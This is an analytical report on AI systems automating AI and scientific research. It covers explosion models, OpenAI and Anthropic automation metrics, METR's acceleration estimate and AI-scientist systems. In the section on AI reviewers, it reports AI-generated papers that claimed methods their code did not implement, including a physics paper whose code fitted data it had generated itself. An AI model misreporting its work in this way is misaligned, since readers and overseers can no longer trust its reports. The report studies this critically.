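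Neither kind of progress is enough by itself. If AI became more efficient without learning new tasks, the tasks people still had to do would soon hold up the work. If it learned new tasks without becoming more efficient, a company would have to spread the same compute over more and more work. Tadepalli therefore calculates a separate return for each kind of progress, and both have to be above 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

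He estimates the return for capability at 3.45, using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the length of tasks AI can complete. The return for efficiency is only 1.07. The 95% intervals are wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. The outcome depended mainly on how quickly AI became more efficient. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

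In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates research completely. The human share keeps shrinking towards zero, and researchers concentrate on whatever is left. With his elasticity of 0.61, each halving of the human share raises the ceiling on research output almost sixfold. Steady progress in automation can therefore keep raising this ceiling even if humans always do some of the work. This is an important qualification to the problem of the last 1%, but it depends on the human share continuing to shrink at a constant rate as technology improves, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

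Tadepalli leaves out compute for experiments and training, so the 49% is closer to the chance that the other obstacles would not stop an explosion than to the overall probability of one.

### Does the loop sustain itself today?

Cunningham and colleagues test whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself with the AI of 2026. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. The loop can sustain itself only if the product of three numbers is above 1.

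| Quantity | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year |
| Gain in research effort for each index point | 0.09 | Engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them |
| Response of the index to algorithmic efficiency | 6.5 | The relationship between the index and training compute |
| Product | 0.59 | 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 |

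The 6.5 means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With a return to research of 1, the product reaches 1 if each extra point raises research productivity by about 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so by this test Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

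The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had multiplied their output about fourfold, and over roughly the same period its models gained 16 points, which works out to about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only engineering, which is one of several inputs to research.

If the three numbers stayed constant, a loop with a strength of 0.59 would still multiply the long-run progress that comes from adding people and chips by about 2.4. But if companies stopped adding people and chips, progress would gradually slow.

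The conclusion that the loop is below the threshold is sensitive to the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of a tenfold yearly gain across the whole process of building a model. With that figure, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the product about 1.2. The 9% gain per point is also an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining soon even if it is not yet.

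These results are consistent with the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe, because their calculation starts after full automation. Research effort then grows in proportion to software quality, so the second and third numbers in the table multiply to 1, and whether the loop sustains itself depends only on the return to research. Today those two numbers multiply to about 0.59. The loop could therefore be too weak to sustain itself now but become strong enough later, even if the returns to research stay the same. Chan and colleagues accept that current productivity gains are still below the threshold.

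The two papers differ on how high those returns are. With the value of 1 in the table, full automation would bring fast but steady progress, whereas the estimates from Ho and Whitfill imply acceleration. Researchers are unlikely to settle this until companies publish how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

### Short bursts of progress

Reaching the threshold once would not guarantee that the acceleration lasted. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of a model's training than others, which could produce what they call growth spurts. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminated all the compute used by that step, training would still need half as much compute as before. Some improvements also have a low upper limit. If a program already runs at half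 of a chip's theoretical speed, research can make it at most twice as fast on that chip.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents run out of easy improvements. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding speed-ups at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1%. Cunningham and Shetty compare this to picking apples: the agents quickly take all the fruit within reach, and sending more agents of the same height doesn't help. A taller agent would reach more, so the result casts more doubt on progress from running more copies of one model than on progress from a loop that keeps producing better models.

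### Hardware and money

In the software loop, the stock of chips is fixed, but AI can also help increase it. AI can design better chips, and companies can use the revenue from better AI to buy more. More chips allow more experiments, which eases the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to include these effects. The strengths of the loops add up, so several loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration can sustain one together. If the software loop has a strength of 0.59, the loops that run through money and chips would need to contribute another 0.41. Nobody has a good estimate of how much they contribute, because that depends on how much each improvement in AI raises output or revenue.

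Davidson, Halperin and colleagues worked out the general theory of when this happens in a 2026 paper, *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* They treat AI as one part of a network of technologies that help improve each other. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. There are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest.

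These wider loops are also slower, because each round involves building something. Chip factories take years to construct, and data centres need power and permission. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. But a company doesn't have to wait for the whole economy to grow. AI companies already use their revenue to buy more chips, and investors lend them money because they expect much larger revenue later.

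### Narrow and broad capabilities

Whether automated AI research would lead to PASTA depends on what kind of AI it produced. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into the software loop. AI research could therefore accelerate for some time while medicine and the economy continued much as before.

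AI could automate AI research before it automates other sciences because of how it learns. Recent progress in mathematics and programming has come largely from letting models attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This method also suits AI research, since an AI researcher can change a training program, run it and see whether the model improves. Biology rarely offers such quick checks, and the internet doesn't contain the data needed to make up for them. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress.

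Measures of AI progress can hide this difference. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. That number could rise to infinity just because the system gets every task of a certain kind right, and the system might still be unable to learn a new job or have an original idea. An apparent explosion in a measure based on programming tasks would therefore be weak evidence that AI could run a biology laboratory.

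Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. They imagine AI solving old puzzles in mathematics and making breakthroughs in computational chemistry while messier fields advance slowly. But they don't expect progress in the two groups of fields to stay fully separate, since a system optimizing only its test scores might discover a much better way of learning. With a method that learns from dozens of examples instead of millions, AI could make progress in fields where each example takes a month in the laboratory.

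## How much AI research is automated inside the companies

Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration depends on how much AI adds to AI research, which outsiders can't observe directly. Anthropic pointed out in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing such evidence. They chose what to release and measured different things, so their headline percentages are easy to misread.

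### Unaided tasks at OpenAI

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026. They concern the company's coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by writing and running code. OpenAI estimated how often an agent finishes a researcher's task without human intervention. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

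Success varies widely with the type of work. The figures below come from accounts of the report in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

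| Work delegated to agents | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The 46% figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it doesn't mean that AI does almost half of OpenAI's research. Success rates on single tasks also overstate success rates on whole projects. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, and each had an independent 46% chance of success, an agent would complete the project unaided about 2% of the time. In practice, agents can retry and people can fix a failed step, but someone has to notice the failure first.

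OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve writing code to run models. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the average success rate is 52%. If they learn from experience and delegate three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the average rises to about 66% with no improvement in the agents. The success rate could also understate improvement, because people tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust a system. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the rise since March reflects better models.

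The success rates come from AI judgments. In its earlier report, OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge whether a task had succeeded and how long it would have taken a person, and it dropped cases with an uncertain outcome. It has since revised the method. Leaving out uncertain cases is reasonable, but research produces many of them, and they are probably not a random sample.

### The "research intern"

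In that earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. By this it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The phrase "under human direction" is an important qualification, because over the previous six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. The September success rates therefore included a good deal of human help, whereas the November rates count only unaided work, so the two series are not comparable. Even in October, agents working alone failed at about two in three tasks of that length. OpenAI's claim can still be true as worded, since interns can need regular correction, but the system it describes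 is far from one that could be left alone for days.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' work using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The agents' work in every category grew between January and August. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the text they produced, and people still set priorities, chose which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up or deploy a system. Every project still has to wait for these decisions. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would have to make at least some of them.

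### Who had the ideas

For the November report, OpenAI asked researchers where the key ideas behind two of its models came from. They gave different answers for GPT-6 Astra, launched in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the report.

For the first model, the researchers who worked on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, credited people with every central idea they named and said AI had helped implement those ideas. For the second, according to Infobae, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with identifying key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training (the later stages that shape a model's behaviour) and in safety monitoring attributed all their ideas for both models to people.

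This evidence is thin, but it concerns the part of research that the success rates don't measure. The interviews covered only ideas that researchers happened to name, and credit for an idea that emerges from a long conversation is hard to divide. People may also give a colleague more credit than a tool, or overrate a tool that impressed them. Still, within a few months the pretraining researchers went from naming no AI contributions to naming at least two. One interviewee expressed "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026). Others complained that agents lack research judgement and produce "AI slop", low-quality work that people must check closely before building on.

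In a small experiment outside the companies, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both resulting studies. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and the companies have built stronger models since. But the result fits the pattern at OpenAI, where agents are better at carrying out the steps of a project than at judging what would make it worth doing.

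### Anthropic's index

On 17 September, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work. The figure is for August, and the company put the share in February at under 1%. It comes from a prototype that Anthropic calls its R&D Automation Index, which rates each kind of work on a scale from Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels:

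- **AL3:** AI collaborates with people and can do large parts of a task under close direction.
- **AL4:** AI "leads", which means that it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI works fully autonomously, from spotting a problem to deploying the solution.

Anthropic rated its work using internal records such as Slack messages, and placed more than 90% of it at AL3 or above and none at AL5. In an example that The Rundown AI takes from Anthropic's post, Claude diagnoses a broken data pipeline, repairs it and tests the repair, then asks an engineer whether to deploy it. Answering takes the engineer perhaps a minute, but the work counts as AL4 because Claude can't finish without the answer.

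The index averages these ratings, weighting each task by the human working time it involves. This is a sensible way to measure how much labour AI has taken over, but it gives little weight to brief decisions with large consequences, such as which design to use for the next big training run. The scale's sharp cutoffs may also make the rise look more sudden than the change in Claude was. If a modest improvement moved many tasks from just below AL4 to just above it, the share that Claude "leads" could jump while the work sped up only a little.

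Another weakness is that Claude produced some of the ratings. If a newer Claude rates the same work more generously, the index rises even though the work hasn't changed. Anthropic could test this by having one fixed model and a panel of people rate the same set of old records. For now, the index is good evidence that engineers give Claude broader instructions than they did in February, but weaker evidence about how much faster Anthropic's research goes.

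Anthropic's 26% also can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because a company could score high on one measure and low on the other. OpenAI's figure is the share of delegated attempts that succeed without help. Anthropic's is the share of all measured work where Claude can do most of the job under supervision.

### Real tasks and benchmark tasks

METR's widely cited measure of AI ability is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Its tasks have clear outcomes that a computer can check. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used AI companies' internal data to test whether such results carry over to real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33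 times as long, and six hours for Google, 41 times as long.

He also finds that the gap is widening. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% task length doubled with each gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At OpenAI's recent pace of about 16 points a year, the length should double in under four months, but Naam reports that it grew far more slowly at OpenAI between June and October.

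Naam's main point, that testing on clean tasks overstates AI's abilities, is convincing. METR accepts it and has been working on less tidy tests. But the gap looks as large as it does because of the choice of an 80% success rate. Researchers sometimes ask for things that are vague or impossible. If 15% of requests were like that, agents would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and their score at that level would barely rise even as they became much better at long tasks. Naam adjusts for this, which raises his figure to 16 minutes, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

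Agents at the same company completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, so the task length at which they succeed half the time must be about two hours. That is well below the 16 hours or more that METR measured on its own tasks for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks also nearly tripled in seven months. The success rate needed depends on the job. An agent that works half the time is useful to a researcher who can easily check the result, but fully automated research would need a much higher rate, or agents that reliably catch their own mistakes.

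### Activity and progress

The measures that have grown fastest at OpenAI all track activity, and agents can be very active without bringing better models much closer. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The table shows this increase alongside other changes at the company.

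| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens of the median researcher | November 2025 to June 2026 | More than 50-fold |
| Running time of agents per researcher | May to October 2026 | 11-fold |
| Median daily spending on agents, at list prices | Mid-August to October 2026 | About fourfold, from just over $600 to $2,400 |
| Unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks | March to October 2026 | Twofold |
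| Yearly gain on a capability index | Since August 2025, against Epoch AI's trend since late 2024 | About 1.2-fold, 16.4 points against 14 |

Only the last row measures the intended result of the work, which is faster improvement in the models. OpenAI calculated its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index using a different mix of public and internal tests, so its figures are not directly comparable with Epoch's, as TechRadar notes. Even so, the pace of improvement rose by only about a sixth, far less than the elevenfold increase in the work of agents.

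An agent's running time includes failed work as well as successful work. OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output, but an agent that spends eight hours on an approach that fails also adds a workday. Spending at list prices similarly measures how much computing the agents use, and it can rise because agents have become more useful or because researchers have become less careful about what they ask for.

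Code and experiments are closer to the goal, though they have the same problem. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's supply of compute had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. When code takes less effort to write, people also write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write before. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, argued that a large rise in code need not mean an equal rise in research. By Amdahl's law, if coding takes half of a researcher's time, instant coding can at most double the number of results. If the amount of code more than doubles, the extra code must be going into something less valuable.

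The capability index could also understate what AI contributes. If ideas in AI are getting harder to find, as they are in semiconductors, OpenAI's progress might have slowed without its agents. The index lags too, because research that agents helped with in October can affect it only once a model has been built with that research. A nearly steady trend is therefore compatible with a substantial contribution from AI, but not with eleven times the agent work having brought anything close to eleven times the progress.

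### What researchers think agents are worth

Surveys are another way to estimate uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the full team without agents, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people without them. This assumes output is proportional to the number of people. If compute also limits the team, losing 40% of the staff reduces output by less than 40%, and the implied uplift is lower.

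Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. The answers came from informal polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, citing the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's own past research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

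The gap between 1.7 and 12 probably comes more from the questions than from differences between the two companies. People asked how much faster they work tend to think of the tasks that AI made easy. People asked about giving up colleagues have to consider the whole team's work, although the choice is hypothetical. The question about colleagues seems the better guide, and it could be asked in the same form at every company.

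### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR took no payment, and its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index and included unreleased models. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier rate.

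METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. If that share applied to the whole estimate, AI would have added about 0.7 times the earlier pace and other causes about 0.2 times. Without AI, Anthropic would then have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The size and cause of the acceleration are open to dispute. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this last difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Naam thinks much of the gain came from Anthropic catching up with the leading companies. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who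 find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

The 12-fold productivity that staff reported and the twofold pace that METR measured are less contradictory than they look. Under Ho and Whitfill's formula for labour and compute, 12 times as much effective labour would raise research effort only about 2.3-fold if compute stayed the same. A very large effect on individuals could therefore produce only a moderate effect on the company. This doesn't confirm the staff's figure, because METR measured gains in models, not research effort.

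In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its own pace. METR's estimate of 1.9 is in tension with that, though it is slightly under two and its interval extends to both sides of two. METR also had newer models to include, and Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration as a threshold. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, read the report as showing that the company had already crossed it. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

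Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His reason is serious, but the strongest claim of acceleration still rests on METR's judgement of data that only METR and Anthropic have seen. The measured gains are also on well-specified tasks and may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

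### Better measures

OpenAI wants governments to require AI companies to track and publish their progress towards AI that improves itself. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, OpenAI released a record later in November of how the perplexity of its pretrained models had changed over time. It asked other companies to do the same and proposed the measure as a way to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, so lower is better. It has no pass mark, so it remains useful after models have solved every problem in a benchmark. But comparing companies would require testing their models on the same text, and the measure would miss gains from post-training. Perplexity also falls when a company uses more compute, so readers could learn little from the record about AI's contribution unless the company published its compute as well.

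A controlled comparison would separate AI's contribution from other factors. A company could randomly choose some projects to go without the latest agents and measure how much longer those teams took to reach the same result. Even a few dozen projects would provide better evidence than another year of rising token counts. But the experiment would slow those projects substantially if the researchers at OpenAI are right that losing their agents for three months would be as bad as losing 40% of their colleagues.

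## How AI systems carry out research in mathematics, biology and other sciences

The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic concern AI research, whereas PASTA would have to cover every science. In 2021, Karnofsky outlined two ways developers might build PASTA. One was to train separate AIs as writers, judges and managers, using examples of good work from people who already did these jobs. The judges' verdicts would also help train the writers.

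The other route was to train a general learner. It would need an enormous amount of trial and error to acquire basic abilities such as learning from a textbook. After that, it could learn a particular science about as efficiently as a person does.

Current systems are closer to the second route, but they keep the first route's division of labour. Developers instruct a general language model to act as a researcher, critic or manager, so one model can fill every role. The model can also apply a textbook method without further training if someone adds a summary of the method to its instructions. Some systems include AI judges, but these often only score finished work and don't train the model that produced it.

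Less ambitious uses of AI in science are much better established. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes machine learning on scientific data as decades old and now commonplace. Systems that help scientists review literature, design experiments or analyse data are newer. Systems that attempt a whole project bear most directly on PASTA.

### From an idea to a finished paper

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, takes a machine learning project from idea to finished paper. According to *The AI Scientist* (2024), the first version could produce hundreds of "medium-quality" papers in a week. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe a newer version that works in four phases:

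1. A user names an area of machine learning. The language model builds up a list of research directions, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and a plan for an experiment. It searches a database of papers and the web, and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
2. The model writes code for the experiment, runs it and takes notes on the results. If it has no human-written template to start from, it tries many variants of the code and develops the best ones. It first gets a simple version working, then tunes the settings and carries out the research plan. Finally, it removes parts of the method one at a time to see which of them matter.
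3. The model fills in a blank conference template section by section, using its notes and plots. It searches the literature over 20 rounds and writes a justification for each paper it cites.
4. An "Automated Reviewer", also built on a language model, writes five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

Yamada and colleagues tested the system at a 2025 workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. They submitted three papers, and reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, almost certainly enough for acceptance, but the team withdrew it as planned. The paper reported a negative result, which suited the workshop's focus on ideas that had not worked.

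Yamada and colleagues call this the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, three average submissions would have had about a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. People also chose the most promising outputs at each stage, but did not edit the papers. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the result is a better guide to how such a system works than to how good its papers could now be.

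### What an AI reviewer misses

A system that can write hundreds of papers a week needs a way to find the good ones. Yamada and colleagues checked the Automated Reviewer against real conference decisions and concluded that it was about as accurate as human reviewers, though its errors are very different from theirs. The human figures below come from a 2021 experiment that measured how well reviewers at another conference agreed with each other.

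| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, on papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy does not show this difference because it gives equal weight to the two kinds of error. Suppose that 10 out of 100 AI-written papers deserve acceptance. At these rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 8 of the good papers and 47 of the bad ones, while human reviewers would accept about 5 good papers and 15 bad ones. The Automated Reviewer would reject fewer good papers, but someone would have to read 55 accepted papers to find the 8 good ones.

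Yamada and colleagues also report that newer models and more compute both produce better papers, but they measured quality with the Automated Reviewer. The improvement is probably real, since the underlying models have become better at programming, but part of the increase in scores could come from better writing.

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports an outside test of an early, template-based version of the system. The system failed to run five of twelve ideas because of coding errors, often cycling through flawed versions of the same code. In one experiment that did run, the code was supposed to compare four settings of a method but used the first one every time.

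A later version of the system made mistakes that are harder to notice. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a paper that claimed to use two standard programs for simulating particle collisions, but its code fitted a simple formula to data that the code had generated. Another paper claimed to model the noise in a quantum computer, but its code contained no such model. These examples come from the developers of a rival system, who also relied on a single AI judge for their scores. However, a mismatch between a paper and its code is easier to confirm than a score, and a reviewer who reads only the paper would miss it. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against trusting an automated reviewer alone.

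Human judges can have a stake in the comparison. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, the people who rejected the agents' two papers knew the subject very well, but they had written the original papers on the same questions. Reviewers who did not know which paper came from an agent would provide stronger evidence.

### Searching for better programs

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) writes programs for problems where a computer can score how well each program works (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, 2025). Many scientific problems have this form, including forecasting an epidemic and labelling satellite images.

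A user describes the problem and supplies the data and a formula for the score. A language model writes a program, ERA runs it and calculates its score, and the model rewrites it to try to raise the score. ERA keeps the model's attempts in a branching tree, because the model could easily get stuck if it worked only on its latest version. A search algorithm chooses which attempt to develop next, favouring programs with high scores but sometimes trying a neglected branch. On 16 practice problems from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, this method worked much better than having the model write 1,000 separate programs and keeping the best.

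One of the scientific tests concerned gene activity in individual cells. Data from different laboratories vary for technical reasons, and researchers who combine them have to remove this variation without removing real biological differences. Nearly 300 tools exist for the task. ERA's best program scored 14% higher than the best published method on a public leaderboard. Much of its advantage came from combining two existing methods, which ERA first did in attempt 429. Aygün and colleagues ran the search on separate data, so the program could not adapt to the leaderboard's data.

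ERA built 87 methods in all, and 40 of them beat every published method on the leaderboard.

| Source of the idea | Methods built | Beat the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods, plus one attempt without advice | 11 | 6 |
| Combinations of two of those methods | 55 | 29 |
| Gemini Deep Research, a literature search tool | 9 | 4 |
| AI co-scientist, Google's system for generating hypotheses | 12 | 1 |

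Ideas from the co-scientist, a system designed to generate hypotheses, did worst, though twelve ideas on one problem are too few to judge it. Pairing published methods worked more than half the time. The results suggest that ERA's strength was in carrying out known ideas more thoroughly than people had time to. That can still be very useful, since scientists rarely test hundreds of versions of their own software.

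In epidemiology, ERA forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions across the United States. The usual standard is an ensemble, coordinated by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, that combines forecasts from dozens of expert teams. ERA's average error score was 26, about 10% lower than the ensemble's 29. However, Aygün and colleagues ran this test after the season had ended, using data available on 1 May 2025, whereas the other teams had to forecast each week during the season. If health agencies had corrected some of the early figures by then, ERA would have had more accurate data than the other teams. A season of live forecasts would show whether the advantage is real.

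ERA depends on people to choose the score. A program that predicts hospital admissions more accurately may not help explain why infections rose, because the score doesn't measure that. Many scientific questions have no obvious score, such as whether a new concept will help other researchers think about a problem.

### Mathematics

Mathematics suits this kind of search because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The kissing number problem, for example, asks how many non-overlapping spheres can touch another sphere of the same size at once. The answer is 12 in three dimensions but unknown in most higher dimensions. If a program proposes an arrangement with more spheres than any known one, a computer can quickly measure the distances and confirm that none of the spheres overlap. This proves a lower bound, meaning that the kissing number is at least that high. According to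 Zitnik, programs that propose and score a great many candidates have found better bounds for some decades-old open problems.

A better bound leaves open whether some other arrangement could fit one more sphere. Ruling that out requires a proof that covers every possible arrangement, which a program that only produces examples can't provide.

Computers can check arguments too, if a person or an AI writes them in a formal language. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, its axioms and results it has already checked. Mathematicians can therefore rely on a very long AI-written proof without reading every line. Proofs in ordinary language lack this guarantee, and specialists may need months to check a difficult one.

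A proof checker such as Lean verifies only that the formal statement has been proved, so someone still has to make sure that the statement matches the intended problem. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 when both are treated as natural numbers, because the natural numbers contain no negatives. A careless translation can therefore turn a difficult question into an easy one, and an AI could prove the easy version correctly. Lean also doesn't check whether the theorem was worth proving.

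### Biology and robotic laboratories

Biologists have to test an AI's hypotheses with experiments, because a proof assistant can't check them. Google's co-scientist tries to pick out the more promising hypotheses first. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) describes an "idea tournament" in which AI agents propose hypotheses, debate them and score them for novelty and feasibility. Scientists then choose which to test. The scores come from language models, so a false hypothesis can still win.

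Researchers at Stanford University used the co-scientist to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. It helped them identify vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, which they tested on organoids, small pieces of lab-grown tissue that resemble an organ. A protein involved in scarring changes how cells package their DNA, and vorinostat reduced this change by 91%.

The 91% is a real laboratory result, but it measures a change inside cells, not a reduction in scarring in patients. Doctors already know a good deal about vorinostat's side effects, which could shorten its development. But only a clinical trial can show whether it helps people with fibrosis and whether the dose they would need is safe.

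Zitnik notes that several AI systems have produced findings that laboratories later confirmed. But the evidence for the full cycle, in which an AI uses experimental results to revise its hypotheses and propose new tests, is still often anecdotal. One successful drug candidate is much weaker evidence of a system's ability if the system proposed 300 candidates than if it proposed three. To judge these systems, outsiders need to know how many ideas they proposed, how many scientists tested and how many failed.

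*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends testing AI on results that nobody has published yet, so that it can't repeat an answer from its training data. Biology already does this in CASP, a competition in which programs predict protein structures before the structures are released. The paper also recommends reporting how much human work went into a result. In the fibrosis study, people chose the disease, selected a candidate and ran the experiments, so it would be misleading to credit the discovery to AI alone.

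Robotic laboratories could reduce human work. A robot can move liquids between containers all night, and software can send it the next experiment as soon as the last one finishes. "Robot Scientist" studies have tested whether machines can check hypotheses through physical experiments since at least 2004. Yamada and colleagues think the approach behind The AI Scientist could extend to automated chemistry laboratories, though their system has run experiments only on computers.

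Robots can also record everything they do, including failed experiments that scientists might never publish. In Zitnik's proposal, AI would link each result to the hypothesis that led to it and continually reassess the hypotheses, while scientists chose the next experiments. This would give AI better feedback, but each result would still be noisy, and a system might need several rounds of experiments to learn that a promising result was due to chance.

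### A community of AI researchers

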